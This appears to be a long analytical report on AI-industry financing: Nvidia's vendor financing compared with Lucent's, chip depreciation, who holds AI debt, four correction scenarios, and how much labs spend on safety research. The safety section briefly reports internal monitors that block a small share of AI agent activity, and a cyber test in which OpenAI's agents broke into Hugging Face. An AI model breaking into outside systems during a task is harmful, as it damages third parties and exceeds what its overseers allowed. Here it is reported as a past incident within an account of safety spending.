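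Data-centre chips are also in heavy use. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in a November 2025 company statement that "cloud GPUs are sold out" (graphics processing units, or GPUs, are the main type of AI chip). In August 2026 he said that only a supply shortage kept Nvidia's growth forecast down to 70%. Huang had an obvious interest in saying so. But according to Rijo, Anthropic spent about $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, which suggests that its long-term contracts didn't provide enough.

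The clearest difference from telecom is probably that the AI chips are being used. That is less reassuring about what would happen in a correction, because a lab can keep its chips busy by spending investors' money on training. If that funding stopped, some chips could become idle even if the number of people using AI stayed the same.

Nvidia's sales are more concentrated than Lucent's were. Three direct customers accounted for 16%, 15% and 13% of Nvidia's revenue in the first half of the fiscal year, according to Hudson Labs, while AT&T and Verizon together accounted for 23% of Lucent's in 2000. Nvidia's direct customers may not be the companies that use the chips, since some of them build servers for others. Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of the $107.6 billion of data-centre products that Nvidia sold in its latest quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B,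 up 103% YoY* (2026). Sales to everyone else had almost tripled in a year.

Estrada (2026), in *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from*, called Nvidia's growing business outside the hyperscalers the "toughest rebuttal yet" to people who think AI is a bubble. That growth is a good answer to the worry that a few giant companies could stop buying. But smaller companies usually have less cash and are more likely to need Nvidia's help to pay, as Tunguz argued.

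The hyperscalers also rent many of their chips to the same few labs, so the final demand is more concentrated than it looks. According to Nvidia, Huang answered that one lab had been driving the build-out in 2025, but several were driving it in 2026. Having several labs makes Nvidia less vulnerable if one fails, but it helps less if investors lose confidence in all of them.

In *This is the problem with the circular AI economy* (24 November 2026), the Financial Times columnist Rana Foroohar considered what would happen if the "Jenga tower" of Nvidia's vendor financing collapsed. The image fits the deals, which depend on one another, but it fits Nvidia as a whole less well, because most of its sales go to companies that can pay without its help.

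Andrew Odlyzko, the mathematician who measured the telecom overbuilding, made a similar distinction in Global Finance. He was sure Nvidia would survive slower growth in AI, but thought its value could fall severely as its orders collapsed. He thought the circular deals could make that adjustment worse.

### How fast do chips lose value?

When a neocloud can't repay a chip-backed loan, the lender may have to sell the chips, so it matters how long they stay useful. dshr (2025), a technology blog, estimates that hardware with a short life makes up about 60% of the cost of a new AI data centre. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University, quoted by Global Finance, argues that chips last only one to three years, because they wear out and better ones replace them, but that companies spread their cost over five or six years. Burry has made a similar complaint.

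The number of years over which a company spreads the cost of its chips changes its reported profit but not its cash. Suppose a neocloud buys $1 billion of chips that bring in $300 million a year after running costs. It would report a profit of $133 million a year if it spread the cost over six years, or a loss of $33 million a year over three. If it chooses six years and the chips are worthless after three, it has to write off the remaining $500 million at once.

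For a lender, the difference can decide whether the loan is safe. In the earlier example, a neocloud borrowed $800 million against $1 billion of chips and repaid it in equal parts over five years. Here is how the debt compares with the value of the chips, assuming for simplicity that they lose the same amount of value each year:

| End of year | Debt remaining | Chips' value if they last six years | Chips' value if they last three years |
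|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $640m | $833m | $667m |
| 2 | $480m | $667m | $333m |
| 3 | $320m | $500m | $0 |
| 4 | $160m | $333m | $0 |

If the chips last six years, they are always worth more than the debt. If they last three, the lender is short by $147 million after two years and by $320 million after three, unless the customer keeps paying or someone has guaranteed the chips' value.

Cloud companies disagree about which is more realistic. Microsoft and Google lengthened their schedules from about three years to six between 2020 and 2023, and Meta now uses five and a half, according to Tunguz. Amazon also went up to six but cut its schedule to five in 2025. The neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius both rent out AI chips, but CoreWeave uses six years and Nebius uses four.

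The evidence that chips physically wear out within three years is weak. Tunguz cites an estimate, attributed to Google architects, that heavily used chips last one to two years, or three at most. But he also cites an annual failure rate of 9% from the training of Meta's Llama 3 model. At that rate, about 75% of the chips would still work after three years, and 57% after six. Chips may fail more often as they age, so the six-year figure could be too high.

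Obsolescence is harder to predict. If an old chip costs $0.40 an hour to run and rents for $1, its owner will keep it running. If better chips push the rent down to $0.35, the old chip is worth nothing to its owner, even though it still works. How long a chip stays useful therefore depends on the price of compute as well as the chip itself.

In its reply to Burry, Nvidia said that customers were still making heavy use of its A100 chips, which came out in 2020. That is good evidence that chips stay useful for more than three years while they are scarce. In a glut, customers could choose newer chips, and the old ones might lose their value much faster.

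Chips are probably better collateral than fibre was for a lender who has to sell soon, while many companies want them, but worse for anyone who has to wait out a long slump. A buyer could leave cheap fibre in the ground in 2002 and still use it years later, but today's chips may be worth very little by the time demand recovers. The comparison with fibre doesn't quite fit Lucent's own loans, which often depended on network equipment. That equipment also went out of date, and Tunguz says it became worthless when the customers failed.

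One advantage of chips' short life is that a surplus wouldn't last as long as the fibre surplus did. If the industry had 40% more chips than it needed and a fifth of them wore out each year, the surplus would be gone in about a year and a half if nobody bought new ones. That would be good for data centre owners but very bad for Nvidia.

The dispute also matters less for Nvidia's largest guarantee, in Ohio, than for chip-backed loans, because that guarantee covers land, power and the building shell, which should last for decades.

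### What investors can see

Bryan Routledge, a finance professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Global Finance that companies are largely making these deals in the open. Anyone who buys Microsoft's shares, for example, knows they are also buying a little of OpenAI. He is mostly right about the stakes, and Nvidia has published the total of its guarantees. Lucent's investors, by contrast, faced false revenue figures as well as risky loans.

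Some important conditions in AMD's deal with OpenAI and Google's deal with Anthropic are still secret, and the total for Nvidia's guarantees doesn't show how likely Nvidia is to have to pay.

### A verdict for each feature

| Feature | Does it repeat the telecom pattern? |
|---|---|
| Form of support | Partly. Shares are safer than loans for the customer, but the guarantees of 2026 expose Nvidia to losses much like a lender's. |
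| Size against sales | Yes. Nvidia's support is larger than Lucent's with guarantees at their cap, and about the same at an expected loss. |
| Size against cash flow | No. Nvidia could absorb losses that would have ruined Lucent. |
| Customers' revenue | No. The leading labs have large and growing sales, though they have promised to spend much more than they earn. |
| Use of capacity | No, at least while investors keep funding the labs. |
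| Life and resale value | Partly. Chips are easier to sell than fibre was while they are scarce, but they lose value much faster. |
| Concentration | Yes, and more so. Nvidia relies on fewer buyers, and many of their chips end up serving the same labs. |
| Disclosure | Mostly no. Nvidia's reporting is much better than Lucent's was, but important terms of AI deals remain secret. |

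## How could a correction start and spread?

Nvidia earns so much that it could probably survive the failure of several customers. The neoclouds, developers and labs it supports have much less money to fall back on. How far a correction spreads therefore depends on who has lent to these weaker companies and how soon the companies will need more money.

### Who holds the debt

The Federal Reserve found in November that the largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to companies in the AI build-out. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) lists these companies as large technology firms, data-centre developers, special-purpose vehicles, private credit funds and utilities. The risks vary widely. Microsoft will almost certainly repay its banks, but a special-purpose vehicle with a half-finished data centre may never get its tenant. The banks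 are therefore likely to lose only a small part of the $1 trillion, even in a bad year. The Fed called the banking system sound, and its yearly stress tests cover these exposures.

The riskier debt is mostly elsewhere. Lenders often divide a data centre's debt into slices, and those holding the safest slice are repaid first. Suppose a $10 billion data centre has $7 billion of safe debt, $2 billion of risky debt and $1 billion of its owners' money. If it sells for $7.5 billion, the safe lenders lose nothing, while the risky lenders lose three quarters of their money. According to Lichtenberg, the Fed found that the riskier slices belong to high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies (funds that lend to smaller businesses) and other private lenders.

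Banks could still lose money indirectly, because they also lend to private credit funds. Brian Judge, who studies finance at the University of California, Berkeley, fears a run on these lenders like the one in 2007. In *金融稳定应成为美联储AI议程核心* (贾奇, 2026), he argues that doubts about data-centre debt could make short-term lenders pull back. Borrowers who relied on them would then have to sell assets in a falling market and push prices down further. The danger is serious for funds that borrow short-term, but smaller for life insurers, which can usually wait to sell, and for the many private credit funds that limit how quickly their investors can withdraw.

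Michael Barr, a Fed governor, warned in November that opaque financing could make a sell-off worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides". A bank that can't tell which funds own bad data-centre debt may stop lending to all of them. Gomes (2026) had raised a similar concern in August in *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom*.

Many people in the markets share these worries. In September and October, the New York Fed asked 23 contacts at banks, brokers, investment funds and advisory firms about the most important risks to financial stability over the next 12 to 18 months. Twenty of them (87%) mentioned AI, compared with 10 out of 20 in the spring. A broad fall in the price of risky assets was the next most common answer, at 52%.

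The 87% is not a forecast of an AI crash, because the contacts had several worries and could name a risk without thinking it likely. According to Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026), some were worried about cyberattacks, complex financing and the chance that weak AI earnings would pull down the whole stock market.

### What official scenarios cover

Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chairman, said on 16 November that its staff had begun modelling scenarios ranging from an AI growth boom to a disappointment. In January 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated that a moderate fall in AI share prices, combined with tighter credit, would take 0.4 percentage points off global growth that year. The Bank of England is working with banks, insurers and private investment funds to find out how they would act in a severe global downturn, and expects to report in early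 2027.

These exercises cover economies and financial systems. A loss of 0.4 points of growth would be mild for the world economy but could coincide with a very large fall in funding for a few labs. None of the three institutions seems to have estimated that fall.

### How much outside money labs could lose

Suppose a lab spends $90 billion a year and earns $60 billion from its users, so it needs $30 billion from outside. In a normal year it gets half of this by selling shares to ordinary investors. The rest comes from suppliers, who buy shares or let it pay later, and from lenders. The table gives estimates of what the lab would raise in the first year of four possible corrections. These estimates are judgements, not forecasts.

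| Source of money | Normal year | AI shares fall | Credit closes to neoclouds and developers | Another major lab fails | Chip rents collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | $15bn | $9bn | $14bn | $7bn | $10bn |
| Suppliers | $9bn | $7bn | $8bn | $4bn | $6bn |
| Lenders | $6bn | $5bn | $2bn | $1bn | $2bn |
| Total | $30bn | $21bn | $24bn | $12bn | $18bn |
| Fall in outside money | | 30% | 20% | 60% | 40% |
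| How fast it happens | | 6 to 12 months | Weeks for loans, 6 to 24 months for compute | 1 to 3 months | 6 to 18 months |

The worst case matches the 60% fall in what the weaker telecom carriers raised from bonds between the two halves of 2000.

A 60% fall would cost this lab $18 billion, or a fifth of its budget, if its revenue held up. A younger lab with no revenue would lose 60% of its budget. Either lab could delay the cuts if it had cash in the bank.

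The four cases could also trigger each other. If credit becomes hard to get, a neocloud may have to sell chips. That would lower rents and so make lenders even more cautious. The percentages are for each case on its own, so adding them would count some losses twice.

### Shares fall while lab revenue keeps growing

Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, warned on 10 November that disappointing returns on AI could cause a large fall in share prices, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction* (2026). This could happen while the labs are still growing quickly. If investors bought shares at prices based on revenue doubling and it grows by 60%, the shares can fall a long way.

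Hedge funds that invest with borrowed money could make the fall steeper. Suppose a fund has $10 billion of its own and borrows $40 billion to buy $50 billion of AI shares. If the shares fall by 10%, the fund loses half its own money, leaving $5 billion to support $45 billion of shares. To return to its original ratio, it has to sell $20 billion of shares, and if many funds do this at once, prices fall again. This was one of Barr's main concerns, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026).

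Shareholders and hedge funds lose money first. Suppliers that own shares in labs then have to report losses on those shares, and may become less willing to invest. Barr pointed out that large cloud companies and chipmakers have put more than $100 billion into labs and cloud start-ups. This is a small amount for the suppliers but essential for many of the recipients. A supplier that wants to reassure its shareholders can therefore cut these investments with little harm to its business.

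A lab whose share price has halved must sell twice as many shares to raise the same amount. Its owners would probably prefer to raise less and wait for a better price, especially if revenue was still growing. In the table, money from investors therefore falls by 40% rather than disappearing.

Labs raise money in large rounds, so the effect of a correction on a lab depends a lot on when it next needs to raise. Anthropic's cash and the proceeds of its listing come to about three and a half times the commitments that fall due within a year, so it could wait out a slump of a year or more without selling shares. A lab that was about to raise money when the slump began would have to cut spending or sell shares at a much lower price.

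### Lenders stop funding neoclouds and developers

Some lenders have already started to do this. The best measure is the price of a credit default swap, which is insurance against a borrower's default. In October 2026, insuring $10 million of CoreWeave's debt cost more than $1 million a year. Prices this high are generally a sign of distress, according to an S&P Global analyst cited in *What CoreWeave's CDS spike means for AI debt* (Owen, 2026). CoreWeave has taken on more than $51 billion of debt and other obligations.

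By early November, investors who bought CoreWeave's 2032 bond could earn over 16% a year, according to Owen's *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt* (2026). The bond pays 9.625% interest on its face value. CoreWeave doesn't pay more on bonds it has already sold, but a new lender would want something like the higher rate, which few data-centre projects can afford.

The neocloud in the earlier example, which borrowed $800 million at 10% interest, had $20 million to spare in its first year. At 16%, it would be $28 million short, even with the same chips, customer and rent.

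Lenders could cut off credit for several reasons. They may already have bought as much AI debt as they want. 财联社's *英伟达五年期CDS创纪录狂飙，AI循环融资担忧彻底引爆？* (2026) reported in July that even Meta had to pay rates close to those on junk bonds to finance a $12 billion data centre in Texas. AI companies also compete with governments for money. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*, a podcast from August, linked AI borrowing to rising yields on US government bonds. Owen's November article also mentions new political obstacles to data centres.

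A further downgrade of Oracle could make a correction much worse. By July, S&P had cut Oracle to BBB−, one step above junk, according to 龙's *英伟达CDS创纪录飙升，甲骨文遭降级*. Many funds are allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds, so another cut would force them to sell at the same time. Oracle is one of the seven companies in the Fed's $3 trillion count, and its leases support the developers who build for it.

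Developers with half-finished sites, neoclouds that needed to refinance, and holders of the riskier slices of debt would lose money first. The labs would lose less money than in the other three cases, because most of their money comes from investors and suppliers, but they would lose compute. Data centres that are already funded would still open, so the shortage would appear gradually over the next two years. Labs that rent mostly from Amazon, Google or Microsoft would be affected least.

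A lab generally doesn't have to pay for capacity it doesn't receive. A delay therefore reduces its bills as well as its compute, and the lab may need less outside money that year. But a lab that needs the compute to serve its customers also loses revenue.

### A major lab cannot pay for its compute

The most likely trigger is slower growth, because both leading labs have promised to spend much more than they earn. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) gives OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue as $100 billion by July. Judge put Anthropic's share at a reported $60 billion or so in August, which would leave OpenAI with about $40 billion.

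OpenAI's commitments total over $1 trillion over a decade, or $100 billion a year if it spreads them evenly. At 50% annual growth, its revenue would pass $100 billion in the third year, after falling short of the commitments by a total of $50 billion. At 20% growth, its revenue would take about five years to reach $100 billion, and the total shortfall would be about $143 billion.

These are minimum figures, because a lab can't spend all its revenue on compute. Anthropic spent 58% of its third-quarter revenue on compute and infrastructure and still made a small loss. But much of the spending is probably due late in the decade, which gives OpenAI more time to grow. A lab can also renegotiate before it misses a payment, and its suppliers have strong reason to agree if the alternative is the lab's bankruptcy.

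Suppose that fails. A lab has just begun to rent buildings from a developer and chips from a neocloud when it runs out of money. (The numbers that follow are invented, and leave out what the lab's own investors lose.)

The developer spent $12 billion on the buildings, including $10 billion it borrowed. A chipmaker guaranteed that the developer would get at least $9 billion back. The developer looks for another tenant for several months, can't find one, and sells the buildings for $5 billion. The chipmaker pays the $4 billion difference. The lenders get $9 billion and lose $1 billion, and the developer loses the $2 billion it put in.

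The neocloud spent $20 billion on chips and borrowed $16 billion of it, with no guarantee. Its lenders take the chips, sell them for $10 billion and lose $6 billion. The neocloud's owners lose the $4 billion they had put in.

The chipmaker also paid $5 billion for shares in the lab, and they are now worthless. It loses the $20 billion of new chip orders that the lab and the neocloud would have placed over the next year. Other customers cut their orders by $10 billion because they can now get the neocloud's chips cheaply. At a 75% gross margin, the $30 billion of lost orders costs the chipmaker $22.5 billion in gross profit.

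| Who loses | Reason | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders | Buildings and chips sell for less than the debt | $7bn |
| Developer and neocloud | Their own money in the projects | $6bn |
| Chipmaker | Payout on the guarantee | $4bn |
| Chipmaker | Shares in the lab | $5bn |
| Chipmaker | Profit on lost orders | $22.5bn |

The guarantee accounts for only about an eighth of the chipmaker's $31.5 billion loss, and it would be one of the last losses to occur. Investors would sell the chipmaker's shares on the day the lab missed its rent, or earlier if they saw it coming. Lenders would stop making similar loans within weeks. Orders would fall over the next quarter or two, but the chipmaker might not have to pay on the guarantee for a year. If it had already promised to buy parts for the $30 billion of chips, it could also lose some of their $7.5 billion cost.

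Other labs would run short of money long before anyone added up these losses. Investors would ask whether the next lab had the same problem. The chipmaker would want to keep its cash, and lenders would no longer accept a fast-growing lab as a tenant without a guarantee. This is why the table shows outside money falling by 60% within three months.

Some labs could nevertheless gain from a rival's failure. The rival's users would need another model, and its data centres would be available at a discount. A lab with plenty of cash and paying users might end up stronger within a year, but one that still depended on its investors would probably fail before it could benefit.

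### Chip rental prices collapse

Rents could fall because there are too many chips or because people want less AI. The first would be much better for a lab. If chipmakers and cloud companies had built too much, or if new models needed far less computing power for the same work, the lab's revenue could keep growing while its costs fell. If its users were leaving, cheaper chips would do little to make up for the lost revenue.

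In both cases, the losses would start with neoclouds that rent out chips by the hour, which would lose income at once. Those with long take-or-pay contracts would be safe as long as their customers paid. Some of the hourly neoclouds would default on their chip-backed loans. Their lenders would sell the chips, which would push prices down further, and anyone who had guaranteed the chips' resale value would have to pay. The chipmaker would also have to compete with its own used chips.

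If rents fell, a lab with long contracts could be worse off than a rival that had signed none. If they halved, a lab that had committed to paying $10 billion a year for compute would still owe that much, while its rival could rent the same compute for $5 billion. The lab's neocloud could hardly afford to lower the price, since it had promised its lenders the income from that contract.

The table shows outside money falling by 40%, to $18 billion. But at half the old price, $18 billion buys as much compute as $36 billion did before. A lab that had no long contracts and spent all its outside money on compute would get 20% more compute than in a normal year. A lab with long contracts would take the full funding cut but benefit little from the lower prices.

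There was no sign of a glut in late 2026, when Anthropic was still buying short-term compute on top of its long-term contracts. But rents could fall quickly once supply caught up with demand, because a chip owner will accept any rent that covers the cost of running the chip.

### Nvidia's November

Nvidia's brief loss of its chief executive in November 2026 tested investors' trust in the company. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November amid pressure over his private life. The board reinstated him on 23 November, according to Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026). Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, returned to being finance chief.

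Nvidia's shares fell 13% on the day CEO Jensen Huang resigned, and the company had lost about $800 billion in value that week, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Shares Tumble 13% After CEO Jensen Huang Resigns* (2026). The New Indian Express' *Markets whiplashed as Huang quits Nvidia* (2026) reported that other technology shares also fell but recovered the same day. When Huang came back, Nvidia's shares rose by more than 30% in a day.

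Two days later S&P warned that it would probably downgrade Nvidia's AA credit rating because of concerns about how the company was run. It doubted the board's planning for a successor and said that directors "may have compromised their independence", according to Morales (2026), in *Credit rating agency puts Nvidia on notice for possible downgrade*. It expected to cut the rating by only one step, as long as no investigation or new revelation hurt the business. trend's *S&P droht Nvidia nach Führungswirren mit Herabstufung* (2026) reported that the shares fell by more than 7%, which cost shareholders over $250 billion.

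Those two figures imply that Nvidia was worth around $3.5 trillion before the warning, down from a little over $5 trillion in August, so the shares had fallen a long way even after the rebound.

The price of insuring $10 million of Nvidia's debt moved differently from the company's share price. It reached $145,000 a year on 20 November, fell only slightly after Huang's return, and set another record on the day of S&P's warning. 东方财富网's *AI债务风险骤升* (2026) gives these prices and new records for other companies.

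A price like this implies a rough chance of default. If lenders expect to lose 60% of their money in a default, a price of 1.45% a year covers a default chance of about 2.4% a year (1.45 divided by 0.6), or 11% over five years. The real chance is lower, because sellers of insurance also charge for taking the risk.

| Company | Earlier price of insuring $10m of debt for a year | Price in late November | Implied chance of default within five years |
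|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $82,000 (July) | $145,000 | 11% |
| Oracle | $215,000 (July) | $356,000 | 26% |
| CoreWeave | $1.14m (October peak) | $1.53m | 72% |

Nick Ferres, an investment manager at Vantage Point in Singapore, thought lenders had been charging for circular financing and off-balance-sheet promises all along. The prices fit that explanation better than the idea that lenders were mainly worried about losing Huang. If they had been, the price for Nvidia should have dropped sharply when he returned, and it didn't. S&P's warning can't explain why, because the price was still almost at its record the day before the warning. Oracle and CoreWeave also had no such trouble with their leadership.

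The direct effect on labs was small. If the yearly cost of debt that relies entirely on Nvidia's guarantee rose by as much as the price of insurance did between July and November, a lab with $10 billion of that debt would pay an extra $63 million a year. In the earlier example, Nvidia's guarantee saved a lab $700 million a year on the same debt. Even after a one-step downgrade, Nvidia would have an excellent credit rating, whereas Lucent's fell to junk.

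Anthropic raised nearly $120 billion in the same month, $10 billion of it from Nvidia. This is good evidence that labs can still raise money despite a large fall in a supplier's share price. But Huang's departure had nothing to do with demand for AI, and it lasted only 11 days. A fall of the same size after two quarters of weak sales would probably do much more damage.

### The case against a severe correction

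The best argument for optimism is how fast the labs' revenue has grown so far, because slower growth is the most likely reason for a lab to fail. Todd compared forecasts with actual results and found that superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualized revenue by the end of 2026. The two companies passed that figure at least five months early.

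But the build-out needs far more revenue than this. Judge cites an estimate by David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia that this year's $750 billion of spending by the largest cloud companies needs $1.5 trillion of revenue from end customers over the equipment's life. If the equipment lasts five years, that is $300 billion a year, three times what the two labs were earning in July, to cover only one year's spending. The gap is smaller than these figures suggest, because cloud companies also use their chips for search, advertising and other products that already make money.

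Hyperscalers' cash flow is the other main defence. Companies with so much income rarely go bankrupt because an investment disappoints, and they can support weaker partners for a long time. But this protection is weakening. In the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet spent more cash than it took in, for the first time since going public over 20 years ago.

This cash flow protects the hyperscalers better than it protects anyone who depends on them. In a slump, Amazon or Google could improve their own finances by ordering fewer chips and investing less in labs. Those cuts would put any supplier or lab that had counted on the money in trouble.

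Barr was less worried about direct losses than about forced selling. He argued that the debt behind the boom is still limited and that the largest banks have plenty of capital. Falling prices also eventually attract buyers. In late November, Robert Cohen of DoubleLine, a bond investment firm that had warned of an AI bubble, thought AI debt had become cheap enough to buy. Mark Clegg, a bond trader at Allspring, agreed that it was better value but thought its price had not yet bottomed out.

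Of the four cases, lenders cutting off credit to neoclouds and developers seems the most likely, because this had partly begun by November. A major lab failing seems the least likely within the next year. Anthropic has the cash to pay its bills for well over a year, and OpenAI's suppliers would lose so much if it failed that they would probably offer it easier terms first. The chance of a lab failing rises towards the end of the decade, when more of the labs' commitments fall due and the Ohio leases are running.

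## How much do AI labs spend on safety?

Safety research probably takes a few percent of what a leading lab spends on compute. The best figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety work used 6% of its research compute during one week of July 2026. That share would come to roughly $180 million to $420 million a quarter. Figures for other labs are older or measure something other than money.

### Where the money goes

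Safety spending pays for research staff, compute for safety research, testing before release, monitoring and security, and outside evaluators.

Safety staff study how models come to deceive, disobey or cause harm, and how to prevent it. Olson (2026), in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, roughly estimated that the people working on safety at the AI companies "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". Such a plane holds about 300 passengers. If each person cost $1 million a year, which is a guess, the total would be $300 million a year. Anthropic alone was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure by the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

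The researchers also need chips for their experiments, though sometimes very few. In April 2026, Anthropic gave nine Claude agents a safety research problem and about $18,000 of compute. The agents closed 97% of the performance gap they were working on, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The problem was well suited to agents because it had a clear score, which much safety research lacks.

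Testing before release also varies widely in cost. Anthropic's behavioural audit of Claude Opus 5 ran to 3,200 sessions. Its assessment of whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had done too well on most of the relevant tests for them to be informative. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, described this assessment in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

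Monitoring covers both customers who might misuse a model and the lab's own AI agents. Anthropic reported that automated monitors covered all the agent activity on its internal systems in August 2026 and blocked 0.002% of it (박, 2026, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*). Staff reviewed about 50 cases a week. One person could probably review that many, so nearly all the cost must be in building and running the monitors. Security, which includes protecting models from theft, usually falls under the same heading.

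Outside evaluators may cost a lab little money. METR, for example, has said it doesn't take payment from AI companies, though it uses free computing credits from them. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk staff. Even if Anthropic pays them nothing, its employees will have to spend time helping them.

### Why the total depends on the definition

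Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. Better security keeps a dangerous model away from criminals, but a lab would want that security anyway to keep the model away from competitors. Anthropic expected the cyber filters on Claude Opus 5 to intervene 85% less often than those on Claude Fable 5. Fewer interventions are clearly good for customers, but the effect on safety depends on which requests the filters now let through.

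Suppose a lab spends $10 billion on research. It spends $400 million on work it does only for safety, $1.6 billion on work that makes the model both safer and more useful, and the rest on making the model more capable. It could honestly report that safety gets 4% of its research budget if it counts only the first category, or 20% if it counts the first two.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition for a different purpose: limiting the compute that labs use to make AI more capable. They count doubtful cases as capabilities work, because a company under such a limit would be tempted to relabel its research as safety. Under their rule, most of the $1.6 billion would probably count as capabilities, and the lab would report a safety share close to 4%. The rule is sensible for a limit but probably understates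 how much a lab does for safety.

Some costs of safety wouldn't appear under either definition. Fortune reported that OpenAI said in August 2026 it had paused AI training for two weeks after the hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Agents in one of OpenAI's own cyber tests had broken into the site. Two weeks is about 4% of a year's training time. OpenAI may have used the chips for something else, but if they sat idle, the pause could have cost more than a year of some safety teams' work.

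### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6% of AI research compute from 13 to 20 July, and published the estimate in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Research led by AI used about 12% of research compute in the same week, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The two figures may overlap, since an AI agent can do safety research.

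The 6% is a share of research compute, not of all compute, so its value in dollars depends on how much of Anthropic's compute went to research and how much to serving customers. Here is what safety research would have cost out of the third quarter's $9.9 billion bill for compute and infrastructure, if the July week was typical and the spending divided in the same way as the compute:

| Share of compute used for research | Safety research in the quarter | Share of all compute | Compared with revenue |
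|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $178m | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| 50% | $297m | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| 70% | $416m | 4.2% | 2.4% |

Anthropic has many paying users to serve, which makes the last row less likely. The rows exclude researchers' pay and probably also the compute used to screen customers' requests.

Anthropic's compute bill was $8.945 billion for the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). It therefore more than doubled per quarter. If safety's share had fallen from 10% to 6% over that time, safety research would still have received more money, even though the falling share could look like a cut. In a correction, safety spending could fall even if its share stayed the same.

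Anthropic's 6% figure comes from a single week, which is a small sample, and Anthropic decided what counted as safety. 박 explains that outsiders could check the figure if Anthropic published its definitions and let someone else rerun the sorting on a random sample. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) calls for all frontier labs to report their compute by use and have independent auditors verify the reports. Anthropic had a reason to make its figure look high, but 6% isn't very flattering for a company known for safety, so it probably didn't broaden the definition much.

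Lifland's colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, give an example of such a report in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). In the example, a lab uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 4% for other research, mainly safety, so other research makes up 6% of the research total. This matches Anthropic's figure but doesn't independently confirm it, because the example is an illustration and may have used that figure.

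Anthropic has also had reason to understate the cost of safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) thought the company's investor filing played down its willingness to pay real costs for safety. A company about to sell shares wants to look like a normal business, so its statements to investors may give a different impression from its safety reports.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

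박 pointed out that before Anthropic's post, outsiders had no way to check how much labs were putting into safety research. The most specific figures for OpenAI come from former employees or anonymous sources.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can), and that about 16 remained by August. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, was among those who had left. This is one former employee's count, and it excludes people who worked on more immediate problems, such as stopping ChatGPT from helping with crimes. OpenAI has also become much larger since then.

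Publications offer a way to compare more labs. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) collected the titles of research published by Meta, xAI and the three leading labs, and used one of Google's Gemini models to estimate the chance that each title was about safety. But this method counts a short blog post as much as a paper that took a year. DeepMind's titles come from an index of papers, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's come from their websites, where a company may give more space to safety. Labs also keep much of their capabilities research secret, so safety's share of publications is probably higher than its share of spending.

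A company's "safety" spending can include much more than AI safety, as Meta's does. Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate in January 2024 that Meta had spent more than $20 billion on safety and security since 2016 and had about 40,000 people working on them. Most of that money and staff went to Facebook and Instagram, for work such as removing harmful posts and protecting children. A direct comparison with Anthropic's 6% would make Meta look far ahead in AI safety, but hardly anyone believes it was.

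| Lab | Best figure | Where it comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6% of research compute, July 2026 | The company's own estimate | One week, with no outside check |
| OpenAI | 1% to 2% of compute for one team, 2023 to 2024 | Press reports from insiders | Old, and leaves out other safety work |
| Google DeepMind | Share of publications | Model's reading of titles | Doesn't measure money |
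| Meta | 40,000 staff and over $20bn since 2016 | Zuckerberg's testimony | Mostly social media |
| xAI | Share of publications | Model's reading of titles | Doesn't measure money |

None of these estimates gives a usable dollar figure for AI safety at DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more capable than all humans combined. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team. The company promised them 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by then, to use over four years.

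Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the team less than a year after announcing it. Fortune (2024) spoke to about half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said OpenAI had never provided the 20%. They said OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips, even though the team never came close to using the promised amount. In April 2026, Tech Brew summarised a New Yorker investigation that put the team's share at 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

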